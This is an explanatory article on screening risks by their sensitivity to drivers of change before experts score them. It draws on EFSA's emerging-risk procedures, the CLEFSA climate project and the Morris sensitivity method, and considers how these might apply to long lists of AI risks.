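# Screening AI risks by their sensitivity to drivers of change before scoring them

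## Why panels screen risks before they score them

Screening by driver sensitivity shortens a list of possible dangers before experts assess them. A panel first asks how strongly each danger would respond to a large outside change, such as a warming climate or cheaper computing. It keeps the dangers that would respond most and rates only those for likelihood and impact. The method developed largely in food safety and infectious disease, where public agencies must monitor far more dangers than they can study. AI presents a similar problem, though it is less clear that the method would work there.

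Public health agencies face this problem whenever they draw up a risk register, which records the threats an organisation faces, their likely impacts and its plans for them. In *A rapid review of best practices in the development of risk registers*, Kostirko, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reviewed 57 publications on the subject for the Public Health Agency of Canada. They started from the premise that organisations have finite resources, and found that the literature often advised including only the threats of greatest concern when the list was long.

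Lists of AI risks are already very long. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks taken from published frameworks and sorted by cause and domain, had about 770 categories in August 2024 and over 1,700 coded risks in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). Some of that growth is probably repetition, since the compilers add whole frameworks at a time and different frameworks tend to list the same risks. Even a list half as long would be too long for most panels to work through.

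### The basic terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as salmonella in eggs or an AI capability open to misuse. A risk is a hazard combined with the likelihood and severity of that harm. Salmonella is a large risk in a hospital kitchen that serves raw-egg mayonnaise but a small one in a factory that cooks every egg through. The European Union's basic food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), defines a hazard as an agent in food or feed, or a condition of it, "with the potential to cause an adverse health effect", and risk as a function of the probability and severity of that effect. The EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, likewise defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. By these definitions, an entry in a long list of AI "risks" is closer to a hazard until someone has judged how likely and how severe the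 harm would be.

A driver is a factor that raises or lowers many risks at once. Climate change is one, because warmth and rainfall affect both moulds in grain and bacteria in shellfish. For AI, the supply of computing power is an obvious candidate. A capability trend is the measured change over time in what AI systems can do in some area, such as the yearly change in the length of programming task that the best system can finish unaided. *2025 EFSA Annual Report Emerging Risks and Horizon Scanning Activities* (Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a trend in food, which is a change within the system, from a driver, which is the phenomenon underlying that change.

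Screening is a quick first judgement that decides which hazards go on to full assessment, or in what order. Kostirko and colleagues screened articles in the same way. Their search returned 1,171 records, including three duplicates. Two reviewers excluded 1,041 of the rest based on title and abstract, then read the remaining 127 in full and kept 57. They set broad criteria for the first stage to reduce the chance of missing relevant articles, and they practised on 30 articles beforehand. Their agreement at that stage was still only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 for the journal articles from the main search. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Screening hazards is harder than judging whether an article is relevant, so a panel should expect at least as much disagreement.

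Scoring is slower than screening and rates each remaining hazard, usually on likelihood and impact. For example, five microbiologists might each give a pathogen a mark from 1 to 5 on both, with reasons. Organisers usually pick a panel of subject experts to do the screening and scoring. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for instance, offers an expert consensus on which AI risks would do the most severe harm.

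Two methods help such panels reach a result. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. A virologist who gave a pathogen 5 may learn that most of her colleagues gave it 2, and can then keep or change her score. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods that rate options on several criteria and may combine the ratings using weights. If likelihood has a weight of 0.4 and impact a weight of 0.6, a hazard rated 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact gets 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. Multi-criteria decision analysis was the most common way of bringing expert opinion into the registers that Kostirko and colleagues reviewed. The few teams that ran Delphi rounds used them to support it, often to choose the criteria or set the weights.

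### What it costs to score everything

Suppose a panel has 100 hazards and wants five experts to judge each one, at two hours per judgement. Scoring the whole list takes 100 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 expert hours, or five full working weeks for each expert. If the same five experts first screen the list, spending ten minutes each per hazard, the screen takes about 83 hours. If 30 hazards remain, scoring them takes 30 × 5 × 2 = 300 hours, which brings the total to about 383.

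The time saved by screening depends on how quick the screen is and how many hazards it removes. Let N be the number of hazards, K the number that the screen keeps, E the number of experts, h the hours for one scoring judgement and s the hours for one screening judgement. Scoring everything takes N × E × h hours. Screening first takes N × E × s + K × E × h hours, so it saves time whenever s is less than h × (1 − K/N). If the screen keeps 30 of 100 hazards and each scoring judgement takes two hours, screening saves time as long as each screening judgement takes less than 84 minutes. If it keeps 90, the limit falls to 12 minutes, and screening at ten minutes per judgement would save a panel of five experts only about 17 of the 1,000 hours needed to score everything.

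To find out how a driver such as a warmer climate changes the scores, a panel has to rate each hazard at least twice, once under present conditions and once under the stated future. Scoring everything then takes 2,000 hours instead of 1,000, and scoring the retained 30 takes 600 instead of 300. At the same rate, a list of 1,700 entries like the one for AI would take 17,000 hours for a single round, about ten years' work for one person.

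A panel can use the time it saves by screening to collect more judgements on each remaining hazard. If it had 1,000 hours and spent 83 on the screen, it could collect 15 judgements on each of the 30 retained hazards instead of five. The extra judgements help considerably where the data are thin and the result depends on individual opinion. This calculation leaves out the harm from discarding hazards that full assessment would have rated high, which may well outweigh all the time saved.

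### Issues and risks at the European Food Safety Authority

Giving experts more time does not help much when they have little information to work with. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses risks in food and feed, designed its procedure for this problem. The EU's 2002 food law created the agency and gave it an "anticipatory task" of collecting and evaluating information on emerging risks, with a view to preventing them.

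EFSA separates emerging issues from emerging risks. An emerging issue is a recently identified subject that merits further investigation and data collection. EFSA's *Emerging risks and horizon scanning* page defines an emerging risk as one that comes from either a newly identified hazard to which significant exposure may occur, or an unexpected rise in exposure or susceptibility to a known hazard. Whether a subject counts as an issue or a risk depends mostly on the amount and quality of the data. Until experts know something about the hazard and who is exposed to it, they cannot tell whether the subject fits the definition of a risk.

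A recent case is *Corynebacterium silvaticum*, a newly described relative of the diphtheria bacterium found in wildlife and domestic pigs in several European countries. Some strains can produce diphtheria toxin, and Germany has reported two human infections. Nobody knows how dangerous it is to people or whether it can spread through food. Georgiev and colleagues report that EFSA's expert networks considered it a possible early signal but found the evidence too limited to categorise it.

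The procedure has three steps, which Donohoe, Garnett and colleagues (2018), in *Emerging risks identification on food and feed*, reviewed on EFSA's behalf:

1. Identify priority emerging issues. National authorities, stakeholders and EFSA's own scientists put forward subjects in a short standard briefing note. Experts consider how new each one is, how sound the evidence is, how soon harm might come, and how widespread and severe it might be.
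2. Identify data sources and collect data on the issues that remain.
3. Evaluate the issues again, with the new data, to see which are emerging risks.

The experts apply much the same criteria at the start and at the end, and the data collected in between should make the second answer better. Donohoe and colleagues acknowledged that the first answer rested on limited data and expert knowledge, with high uncertainty and low reproducibility. A second group of experts could therefore easily have reached a different list.

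In 2025 EFSA considered 55 topics, took 43 forward for in-depth analysis and had 25 written up as briefing notes. Its networks concluded that four of the 25 were emerging risks, rejected four and decided that 17 needed further information. EFSA reported similar figures for the previous year, with 65 issues, of which 38 were characterised further and seven were found to be emerging risks. So roughly one characterised issue in six ends as an emerging risk. That ratio does not prove that the sifting works well. Donohoe and colleagues pointed out that in 2018 EFSA had no method for estimating how much harm the whole procedure averts, and this cannot be worked out from the yearly counts.

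### Removing hazards and putting them in order

Panels can use a screen to remove hazards from the list or to decide which hazards to assess first, and people often confuse these two purposes.

In the example above, 70 hazards fall below the line. If the purpose of screening is removal, nobody looks at them again, and the panel has in effect declared their risks too small to matter. If the purpose is ordering, the panel plans to assess the 70 later and has claimed only that the next 300 hours should go to the other 30. Removal needs much better evidence than ordering. For instance, a low rating for driver sensitivity may be a fair reason to assess a hazard later, but it is a poor reason to remove one that is already severe, since the rating means only that the risk will stay roughly where it is. In practice, ordering can turn into removal without anyone deciding on it, when the money runs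 out after the first 30 and no one has set a date for the rest.

As of 2018, EFSA's first step was a yes-or-no decision. It produced a list of emerging issues with a description of each, but Donohoe and colleagues noted that EFSA did not weight or rank the issues consistently. They suggested that the agency define levels and weights for its criteria, develop tools for multi-criteria decision analysis and produce a prioritised list. They also found that EFSA lacked a regular cycle for tracking issues and revisiting them as knowledge grew, which a ranked list requires. By 2025 the decision was less final. Topics that did not reach a briefing note stayed under discussion in the networks for possible follow-up, and the 17 issues that needed more information were neither accepted nor dismissed.

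The public health literature separates screening from scoring more clearly. Analysts usually decide which threats belong in the register before they choose and weight criteria, score the threats and rank them. Kostirko and colleagues found that analysts excluded threats with minimal or no known impacts, little relevance to the problem, or no bearing on the capabilities that the agency wanted to test. A new hazard can meet the first of those conditions simply because nobody has studied it. The review includes a partial remedy, a proposal that inclusion criteria deliberately capture unusual threats and those with low probability and high consequence. However, it also found that analysts consistently identified the threats of greatest concern using exposure, vulnerability, likelihood and impact scores from earlier exercises, which works against this remedy. Such scores are easy to obtain and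 fairly reliable for familiar diseases, but they do not exist for a hazard that no panel has scored.

### Why drivers appeal to people who look far ahead

Past scores and known impacts describe past conditions, so preparing for conditions ten years away requires another basis for choosing risks. Drivers offer one because a single driver affects many hazards. EFSA's list of drivers includes climate change, international trade, urbanisation, changing diets and antimicrobial resistance. An analyst who follows a few of these can learn something about a very large number of hazards, including some with no incident record.

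The four emerging risks of 2025 give the idea some support. Georgiev and colleagues list all four as known hazards with unexpected or increased exposure, so the change was in the circumstances around each hazard, which is where drivers act. They mention the climate in two cases. The first is resistance to antiparasitic drugs on farms, which they link to climate change, overuse of the drugs and poor grazing management. The second is bongkrekic acid, a bacterial toxin in fermented foods that becomes more dangerous in warmer conditions. The remaining two risks came from the growing use of plant-based and biodegradable packaging and from the illicit treatment of fish to hide spoilage. This is a small sample, and a panel that watched only the climate would have had no reason to look at the last two.

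Another advantage of drivers such as temperature, trade volumes and the price of computing is that they can be on record years before anyone falls ill or suffers a loss. Donohoe and colleagues thought EFSA's procedure focused too much on single issues over the short and medium term. They described the long term, ten years and beyond, as the outcome of many outside factors, some not yet fully in effect. They also recalled two food scandals, over the dye Sudan I in spices and over horsemeat, in which the authorities had early intelligence but failed to connect their sources. Watching drivers probably would not have exposed either fraud, but the cases show that separate signals may be of little use without a framework for interpreting them. EFSA has since tried such a framework in a project on climate change, with results in 2020.

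Public health specialists widely accept, in principle, the case for considering drivers of change. Kostirko and colleagues argue that the likelihood and impact of pathogens shift with climate, travel, trade, migration and urban growth, and that decision makers who ignore these forces will inevitably miss infrequent, high-impact threats. But they also conclude that further research is needed to understand how drivers modify threats. A panel that screens by driver sensitivity has to judge quickly how drivers would modify every hazard on its list.

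## What it means for a risk to be sensitive to a driver

Experts cannot judge how a driver would change a risk until they agree on what counts as a change. If a panel asks whether salmonella is sensitive to climate, one expert may say yes because warmth affects the bacterium, and another may say no because kitchen hygiene matters more. Both can be right, because the first is judging whether climate has any effect and the second is judging whether it matters more than other factors.

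### A definition

Let R(h, d) be the risk from hazard h when a driver stands at level d and every other driver stays at a stated level. The sensitivity of that risk to a move of the driver from d0 to d1 is the difference:

S = R(h, d1) − R(h, d0)

Suppose salmonella causes 1,000 cases a year in some region and would cause 1,150 if summers were 2°C warmer and the farms, kitchens and population stayed the same. Its sensitivity to that warming is 150 cases a year. EFSA's climate project used a version of this difference, called delta, which is one average expert score minus another.

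The panel has to name the two levels of warming it is comparing for "sensitive to climate" to have a definite meaning, because 4°C may add much more than twice as much risk as 2°C. It also has to give the experts the same assumptions about other conditions. Otherwise, an expert who assumes that refrigeration will improve will give a lower figure than one who does not, and they will seem to disagree about the effect of temperature.

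A panel could use a ratio instead of a difference. A risk that grows from 1 case to 10 has a difference of 9 and a ratio of 10, while salmonella in the example has a difference of 150 and a ratio of 1.15. The difference shows which risks will add the most harm, but the ratio may be more useful to a panel looking for new risks because it picks out small ones that are growing fast.

### What panels confuse with the size of the change

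The simplest claim about a hazard and a driver is that they are linked. This is easy to establish but rules out few hazards, since warmth or rain affects most living things. Counting the links adds some detail. *Systematic Assessment of the Climate Sensitivity of Important Human and Domestic Animals* (McIntyre, Setzkorn and colleagues, 2017) covered pathogens in Europe, and a figure legend in its *Author Correction* (2018) shows that the study counted climate drivers and separated primary from secondary ones. But a count doesn't measure how much a pathogen would change. One linked only to temperature may double in a warmer climate, while one also linked to rainfall and humidity may hardly change.

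Researchers have measured how sensitive some diseases are to climate. *Climate sensitivity is widely but unevenly spread across zoonotic diseases*, a review of infections that pass between animals and people, draws 852 statistics on climate and disease risk from 218 studies of 53 diseases. The statistics are hard to compare because the studies measured risk in different ways, such as by abundance or by number of cases, and a rise in abundance may not lead to more illness.

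Panels can also mistake the driver's rank for the size of its effect. Suppose a given amount of warming would add 50 cases a year of disease A, and a given growth in trade would add 200. For disease B, the same warming would add 5 cases a year and the same trade growth would add 1. Climate is the leading driver of B and a secondary driver of A, yet it adds ten times as many cases of A. An expert asked "How important is climate for this disease?" will probably think about rank and may score B higher.

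The definition also contains no date. To find out how soon a change will come, the panel needs to know how fast the driver is moving:

extra harm per year ≈ extra harm per unit of the driver × units the driver moves per year

If each degree of warming adds 75 salmonella cases and the region warms by 0.03°C a year, cases rise by about two a year. A hazard that responds weakly to its driver can grow faster than that if the driver changes quickly. The harm may also lag behind the change in the driver, for instance if criminals need two years to build tools that cheaper computing has made possible.

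Severity, or how bad the harm is when it happens, is also a separate matter, but it affects the result because R includes it. Suppose an event would kill 10,000 people and a driver raises its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. Expected deaths rise by 10 a year. If the driver also raises the yearly probability of an event that would kill 10 people from 10% to 60%, expected deaths from that event rise by only 5 a year. An expert who thinks only about probability would call the second event far more sensitive.

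### Four hard examples

A single rating hides how some hazards respond to a driver. In the table below, the driver is the amount of computing that $1,000 buys, with today's amount set to 1. The figures are invented and give expected losses in millions of dollars a year.

| Hazard | Computing at 1 | Computing at 2 | Computing at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker poisons a town's water by hand | 500 | 500 | 500 |
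| Thieves break a type of encryption by trying every key | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| Card fraud that banks can catch by checking each payment | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Automated phone scams, personal data scarce | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Automated phone scams, personal data plentiful | 6 | 15 | 200 |

The poisoning is the largest risk in every column, but its sensitivity is zero however the driver changes. Zero is correct because cheaper computing does not help a worker carry out the poisoning with a bucket. The figure is misleading only if the panel takes it to mean that the risk is small.

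Trying every key takes more than ten times the computing power the thieves have, so doubling their computing power makes no difference. The sensitivity is 0 when computing power rises from 1 to 2, and 299 when it rises from 1 to 20. Experts who assume modest growth and experts who assume rapid growth will therefore disagree about whether the risk is sensitive to computing power, even though neither group is wrong about encryption.

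Card fraud shrinks as computing gets cheaper, with a sensitivity of −60 for the move from 1 to 20. A panel looking for growing risks should keep the minus sign and rank card fraud near the bottom. If it ignores the sign, card fraud will rank well above the poisoning. A chip shortage that took computing from 20 back to 1 would increase card fraud by 60.

The phone scams need both cheap computing and plentiful personal data. Either change alone adds 1 to the expected loss, but both together add 195. Statisticians call this an interaction. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a case where changing two factors together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The lecture slides *Experimental Design for Simulation* give a similar example from a simulated game of capture the flag. An analyst who varies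 speed and stealth one at a time misses their interaction and concludes that neither matters. A panel that considers one driver at a time can make the same mistake with the scams.

### The Morris method

People who build computer models have a systematic way to look for such effects. A model takes inputs, which may be drivers such as temperature or trade, and computes an output, which may be a risk. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed a cheap method for finding the inputs that matter in a model with many of them. It changes one input at a time, but from many different starting points:

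1. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, choose a random starting point and run the model.
2. Choose one input at random, move it by a fixed step Δ and run the model again.
3. From the new point, move another input, and continue until every input has moved once.
4. Repeat from new starting points until there are r results for each input.

Each move gives an elementary effect, which is the change in the output divided by the size of the step. For input i of k inputs, with f as the model:

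EEᵢ = [f(X₁, …, Xᵢ + Δ, …, Xₖ) − f(X₁, …, Xᵢ, …, Xₖ)] / Δ

Multiplied by Δ, this is the driver sensitivity defined above, for one move of one driver with the others at that particular point. The modeller then takes the average size of the r effects, ignoring their signs, and their spread:

Mᵢ = [|EEᵢ(1)| + … + |EEᵢ(r)|] / r

σᵢ = √{[(EEᵢ(1) − mᵢ)² + … + (EEᵢ(r) − mᵢ)²] / (r − 1)}

Here mᵢ is the ordinary signed average. A large M means the input matters. A large σ means the input's effect depends on where the model starts, because the response is curved or other inputs change the effect. According to the abstract of Morris's paper, the modeller need not assume that only a few inputs matter or that the output always moves in the same direction.

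Morris averaged effects with their signs, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. If cheaper computing adds 40 to a risk where attackers are ahead and subtracts 40 where defenders are ahead, the signed average (m) may be near zero even though the driver matters in both cases. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, therefore introduced the average of absolute values (M). They recommend computing both, since a high M with a low m shows that the direction of the effect varies.

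The method needs r × (k + 1) runs of the model. Campolongo and colleagues applied it to a model of the chemistry of a sulphur gas that ocean plankton produce. With 56 inputs (k) and ten starting points (r), they needed 570 runs of one to five minutes each, about 10 to 48 hours of computing. They then checked the 14 least influential inputs with a method that requires more computing and found that together they accounted for less than 1% of the variance in each of the five outputs.

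### Why one slope is not enough

The usual shortcut is to measure the slope at a single point, normally present conditions. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (Qian and Mahdi, 2020) compares this shortcut with the Morris method on a small model, Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, in which every input ranges from 0 to 1. The paper measures the slopes with all inputs at 0.1, then runs the Morris method from 100 starting points.

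| Input | Slope at 0.1 | Average absolute effect (M) | Spread (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| X₂ | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| X₃ | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| X₄ | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At 0.1, the slope for X₄ is five times the slope for X₁, but the two variables matter about equally across the whole range. The slope of X₁² is 2X₁, which is small near zero and reaches 2 at the top of the range, so a measurement near zero understates how much X₁ matters overall. X₂ and X₃ multiply each other, so each looks unimportant when the other is small.

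The encryption example is more extreme because its slope today is exactly zero. If a modeller lets computing range from 1 to 20 and losses climb steadily after 10, about half the starting points give an effect of zero and the other half an effect of about 570. The average is close to 300, with a wide spread. The Morris method detects the danger here only because the range extends past the threshold. Over a range from 1 to 5, every effect would be zero, and the method would miss the danger entirely, as the slope does.

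Changing inputs one at a time from a single baseline leaves most combinations untested, and the untested share grows quickly as inputs are added. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, this design leaves more than 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. They consider the Morris method acceptable because it samples effects at many points in that space.

A large spread, σ, does not show whether an input's effect is curved or depends on other inputs. In the small model, X₁ has a large σ because its effect is curved, while X₂ and X₃ have one because they interact. Qian and Mahdi note that σ also cannot identify which inputs interact with which. Methods that require more computation can, and *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties* (Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni, 2009) presents one designed for models with strong interactions.

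### What is lost when experts replace the model

Nobody has a model for most hazards on a long list, so the panel relies on people's judgement. The first thing lost is the Morris method's use of many starting points. With five drivers and ten starting points, the method needs 10 × (5 + 1) = 60 evaluations of each hazard. For 100 hazards and five experts, that makes 30,000 ratings, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. This is five times as long as scoring every hazard in full, if each expert spends two hours per hazard. In practice, a panel asks for one or two ratings per hazard. It gets something close to a single elementary effect, without the spread of results that could reveal thresholds or interactions.

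Ratings are also noisier than model runs. A deterministic model gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs, but an expert may rate the same hazard 3 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon. Sensitivity is the difference between two ratings, so it contains the errors of both. If each rating is typically off by half a point and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by about 0.7 points. An expert's consistent pessimism matters less because it cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other, so the same person should give both ratings.

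A scale from 1 to 5 loses information too. A hazard already scored 5 cannot rise, so the worst hazards can appear insensitive to every driver. If each step is a tenfold increase in harm, a move from 4 to 5 adds far more harm than a move from 1 to 2, although both count as one point.

However, a model is not always more reliable than an expert. In the chemical model that Campolongo and colleagues tested, the error bars on some of the rate constants were almost arbitrary. The model also used a simple parameter for water in the air in place of the dynamic behaviour of clouds, which probably has a strong influence on the chemistry. An expert can take account of something that no one has put into a model, and can explain why. But the panel cannot check whether that judgement would hold under other conditions unless it also asks about those conditions.

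### How experts have rated the drivers themselves

Two European studies asked experts to rate drivers directly. *Categorization of drivers of change for emerging food safety risks* (Hommels, Mourits and colleagues, 2025) ranked 11 drivers of food safety risk using answers from 51 experts in industry, government, research institutes and universities. The experts scored each driver from 1 to 5 on four criteria: how much the driver fluctuates (volatility), how far people can control it, and how likely and how severe its associated hazards are. They also divided 100 points among the criteria. On average, they gave severity 32.2 points, likelihood 27.7, controllability 23.3 and volatility 16.7.

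The team combined the answers with PROMETHEE, a form of multi-criteria decision analysis that compares options in pairs. A driver that beats another on severity and likelihood but loses on the remaining criteria gets 32.2 + 27.7 = 59.9 of the 100 points. The controllability points go to the driver that is harder to control, because the aim was to find the most pressing drivers. A driver's net flow is roughly the average share of points it wins minus the average share it loses, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

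Environmental contamination came first with a net flow of 0.80, followed by geopolitical instability with 0.58 and bioprocesses with 0.50. Legislation, policies and governance came last with −0.74. Experts with different employers gave fairly similar rankings at the top, though government experts put geopolitical instability first and contamination third. They disagreed more about the lower ranks. Management of natural resources came fourth among company experts and academics but tenth among experts at research institutes.

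None of the four criteria measures driver sensitivity. A driver can rank high because its associated hazards are severe, even if a change in the driver would hardly affect them. Volatility comes closest, but it measures how much the driver changes, not how the risk responds. At the last step, the settings that Hommels and colleagues chose also make a narrow win on a criterion count as much as a wide one. They excluded climate change because they considered it a "mega trend" that could overshadow the other drivers.

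Saegerman, Evrard and colleagues (2022), in *First Expert Elicitation of Knowledge on Drivers of Emergence of Bovine Besnoitiosis*, asked about a single hazard, a parasitic disease of cattle that biting flies can carry. Eleven experts scored 50 drivers in eight domains, such as trade, wildlife and climate, by how likely each was to contribute to the disease's emergence in Europe. They then weighted the drivers within each domain and the domains against each other. For each expert, the overall score of a driver was:

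overall score = standardised score × weight within its domain × weight of the domain

Saegerman and colleagues ranked the drivers by their median score across the eleven experts. The experts scored some drivers from 0 to 4 and others from 1 to 4, and the team standardised each score by dividing it by the number of possible marks. A top mark was therefore worth 4/5 = 0.8 on the 0-to-4 scale and 4/4 = 1 on the 1-to-4 scale, which gave drivers on the shorter scale a small advantage.

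Seven drivers ranked clearly above the other 43. Movements of live cattle from neighbouring or other EU countries came first and movements from outside the EU second, followed by silent spread in animals without symptoms and the resulting difficulty of detection. The rest were the spread of the flies, the closeness of infected countries and the density of farms. Leaving out any one expert moved the top five by no more than one rank. This suggests that the ranking didn't depend much on any one expert, but it would be just as stable if all eleven shared a mistaken view. The team did not ask the experts how uncertain they were, because there was so little evidence on the disease, but recommended asking this later.

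### Ranking drivers and ranking hazards

Both studies ranked drivers, but a panel that screens by driver sensitivity has to rank hazards. The word "screening" adds to the confusion because in modelling it means finding the input variables that have a substantive effect on an output (*Design of Experiments for Screening*, 2015). The Morris method is a screen in this sense because it sorts the drivers of one risk. A panel would have to run it separately for each hazard and then compare the results for the driver it cares about.

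To rank drivers for one disease, an expert has to decide how much growth in the cattle trade is equivalent to 2°C of warming, and there is no natural answer. Qian and Mahdi describe one way to make drivers comparable, which is to multiply each input's slope by that input's standard deviation, so that a driver counts for more if it varies more. To rank diseases for one driver, the expert can use the same 2°C throughout, but needs a common measure of harm for a parasite that scars cattle and a bacterium that hospitalises people.

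Some of the drivers in the besnoitiosis study, such as silent spread and difficulty of detection, are features of the parasite itself, so a panel could not use them to rank hazards by how each would respond to a change in the driver. A panel could use climate, but no climate driver reached the study's top ten. Besnoitiosis could still belong on a list of climate-sensitive diseases. Saegerman and colleagues write that climatic changes alter the habitats of the insects that carry such diseases, and the experts may have thought that the cattle trade mattered more. To place the disease on a climate list, a panel would have to estimate how many more cattle would fall ill after a stated warming, and do the same for every other disease under consideration. The study's eleven experts did not have to compare besnoitiosis with any other disease.

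## A worked case: climate change and food safety in Europe

In EFSA's CLEFSA project, experts judged about a hundred possible threats to food, crops, livestock and nutrition, once for the climate of the recent past and once for a warmer one. The besnoitiosis study made no such comparison. EFSA published the project's report, *Climate change as a driver of emerging risks for food and feed safety*, on 25 June 2020 and presented the results at an online session that October.

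The project had a longer time horizon than EFSA's ordinary procedure and involved a wider range of experts. According to Climate-ADAPT, the EU's website on adapting to climate change, the experts came from bodies such as the World Health Organization, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Meteorological Organization, and from climate research projects. This network helped identify the issues and design the scoring tool, a form of multi-criteria decision analysis. EFSA adapted the scoring criteria from those it already used for emerging risks.

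### How an issue got onto the list

EFSA looked for candidate issues by scanning many kinds of sources for early signs and by running a survey. The call for answers went well beyond food safety agencies. Seed World's *Climate Change and Food Safety*, for example, passed it on to readers in the seed trade. The survey's 606 respondents submitted 241 issues. EFSA then merged the issues from all its sources into a list of 129. Merging combined duplicates and added issues from outside the survey, so the drop from 241 to 129 is not a rejection rate.

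To count as relevant, an issue had to pass a test with three parts:

1. Type of change. The issue had to involve something like a new hazard, or greater exposure or susceptibility to a known one.
2. Area affected. The change had to concern food and feed safety, plant health, animal health or nutritional quality.
3. Link with climate change. Climate change had to be a driver of the issue.

Ciguatera, a form of food poisoning, would pass the screen. People get it from eating fish that have built up toxins made by microscopic algae in warm seas. If warmer water lets the algae spread along European coasts, exposure to a known hazard rises, the hazard affects food safety, and water temperature links it to climate. The sale of horsemeat as beef would fail the third part because it has little to do with climate. Heatstroke among farm workers is clearly linked to climate but would fail the second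 part because it is not a food safety problem.

This test was yes-or-no, so it kept the list relevant to climate but did not identify which issues would respond most to climate change. EFSA measured driver sensitivity only when experts scored the issues that had passed.

### Scoring each issue in two climates

Sixty experts rated each issue's impact and its likelihood of emerging on ordinal scales, which rank levels without specifying the distance between them. They gave each rating twice, once for the climate of 1981–2010 and once for 2021–2050. Climate scientists commonly use thirty-year averages because single years vary so much.

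EFSA had planned 693 assessments and received 284, or 41%. These covered 101 of the 129 issues, with an average of 2.8 assessments per covered issue. EFSA had planned an average of 5.4 across all 129.

The choice of reference period could easily mislead an expert. The midpoints of the two periods are forty years apart, and the first period ended a decade before EFSA published the report, so part of the warming between them had already happened. An expert who compared the future with 2020 instead of 1981–2010 would leave out that part and underestimate the change. Experts also had to imagine a different climate while keeping trade, farming and medicine the same, which is difficult when the future period runs to 2050.

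### Why one climate scenario was enough

Climate projections usually cover several emissions scenarios, because nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people will emit. EFSA used only one. The scenarios diverge markedly only around 2045, close to the end of the future period, so the experts would have judged nearly the same climate under any of them.

The delay arises because warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, and that total changes slowly. Suppose, in round numbers, that people have emitted 2,400 billion tonnes so far and now emit 40 billion a year, and that every 1,000 billion tonnes causes 0.5°C of warming. If emissions fall by 1 billion tonnes every year instead of staying at 40 billion, the total after ten years is 55 billion tonnes lower, which reduces warming by about 0.03°C. After thirty years, the total is 465 billion tonnes lower, which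 reduces warming by about 0.23°C.

Averaging over thirty years shrinks the difference further. Only six of the years from 2021 to 2050 fall in 2045 or later. If two paths differed by 0.5°C in each of those six years and not at all before, their thirty-year averages would differ by 0.1°C. An expert scoring in whole numbers could hardly account for that.

A second future would also have increased the experts' work by half, since they would have had to give three sets of scores for each issue instead of two. Even with two sets, they completed fewer than half of the assessments.

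The shortcut would not work for 2071–2100, when the paths lie far apart. It also leaves other uncertainties about the climate. Models that assume identical emissions can still produce different rainfall projections for the same region, and rain may matter more than temperature for a mould in stored grain. The shortcut also requires a driver that is fairly predictable over the next few decades, and the drivers of AI progress may not be.

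### From three numbers to a delta

EFSA had each expert give three scores, the lowest, the most probable and the highest, because a single score would not show how uncertain the expert was. It then fitted a PERT distribution to them, which is a smooth curve that runs from the lowest value to the highest and peaks at the most probable.

Suppose an expert rates the likelihood of an issue in 1981–2010 as 1 at the lowest, 2 most probably and 3 at the highest. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve:

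α = 1 + 4 × (most probable − lowest) / (highest − lowest) = 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3

β = 1 + 4 × (highest − most probable) / (highest − lowest) = 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3

Since α and β are equal, the curve is symmetrical. The share of it that lies below a point a fraction x of the way from the lowest value to the highest is:

share below x = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

The curve is continuous, but the scale has only whole scores, so each score takes the part of the curve nearest to it. Score 1 takes everything below 1.5, which is a quarter of the way from 1 to 3. Putting x = 0.25 into the formula gives about 0.10. By symmetry, score 3 also gets about 0.10, which leaves about 0.79 for score 2. The mean is 2.0. There is a shorter way to find it:

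mean = (lowest + 4 × most probable + highest) / 6 = (1 + 8 + 3) / 6 = 2.0

For 2021–2050, the same expert gives 2, 3 and 4. The curve has the same shape but sits one point higher, and the mean is 3.0. A second expert sees no change, so the mean of that expert's scores is 2.0 for both periods.

| | Mean for 1981–2010 | Mean for 2021–2050 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
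| Second expert | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Panel | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The panel's delta is 0.5, the average score under the future climate minus the average under the reference climate.

Asking for three numbers lets experts record changes smaller than a whole point. An expert who thinks warming makes a bad outcome possible but still unlikely can raise the highest score from 3 to 4 and leave the lowest at 1 and the most probable at 2. The mean then rises from 2.0 to (1 + 8 + 4) / 6 = 2.17. With a single score, the same expert would have to choose between no change and a full point.

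However, the curve gives very little weight to extremes. Suppose an expert gives 1, 2 and 5 on a five-point scale, meaning that the issue is probably minor but could be disastrous. The mean is (1 + 8 + 5) / 6 = 2.33, and the fitted distribution gives score 5 a probability of about 0.1%. The expert may have meant something closer to 5%. The mean is therefore a poor guide for someone who worries mainly about rare disasters, and so is a delta calculated from two such means.

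### How much the climate changed the scores

The median delta was 0.19 for impact and 0.27 for likelihood. If one expert out of four raises the likelihood by a full point and the other three see no change, the delta is 0.25, which is about how much the typical issue moved.

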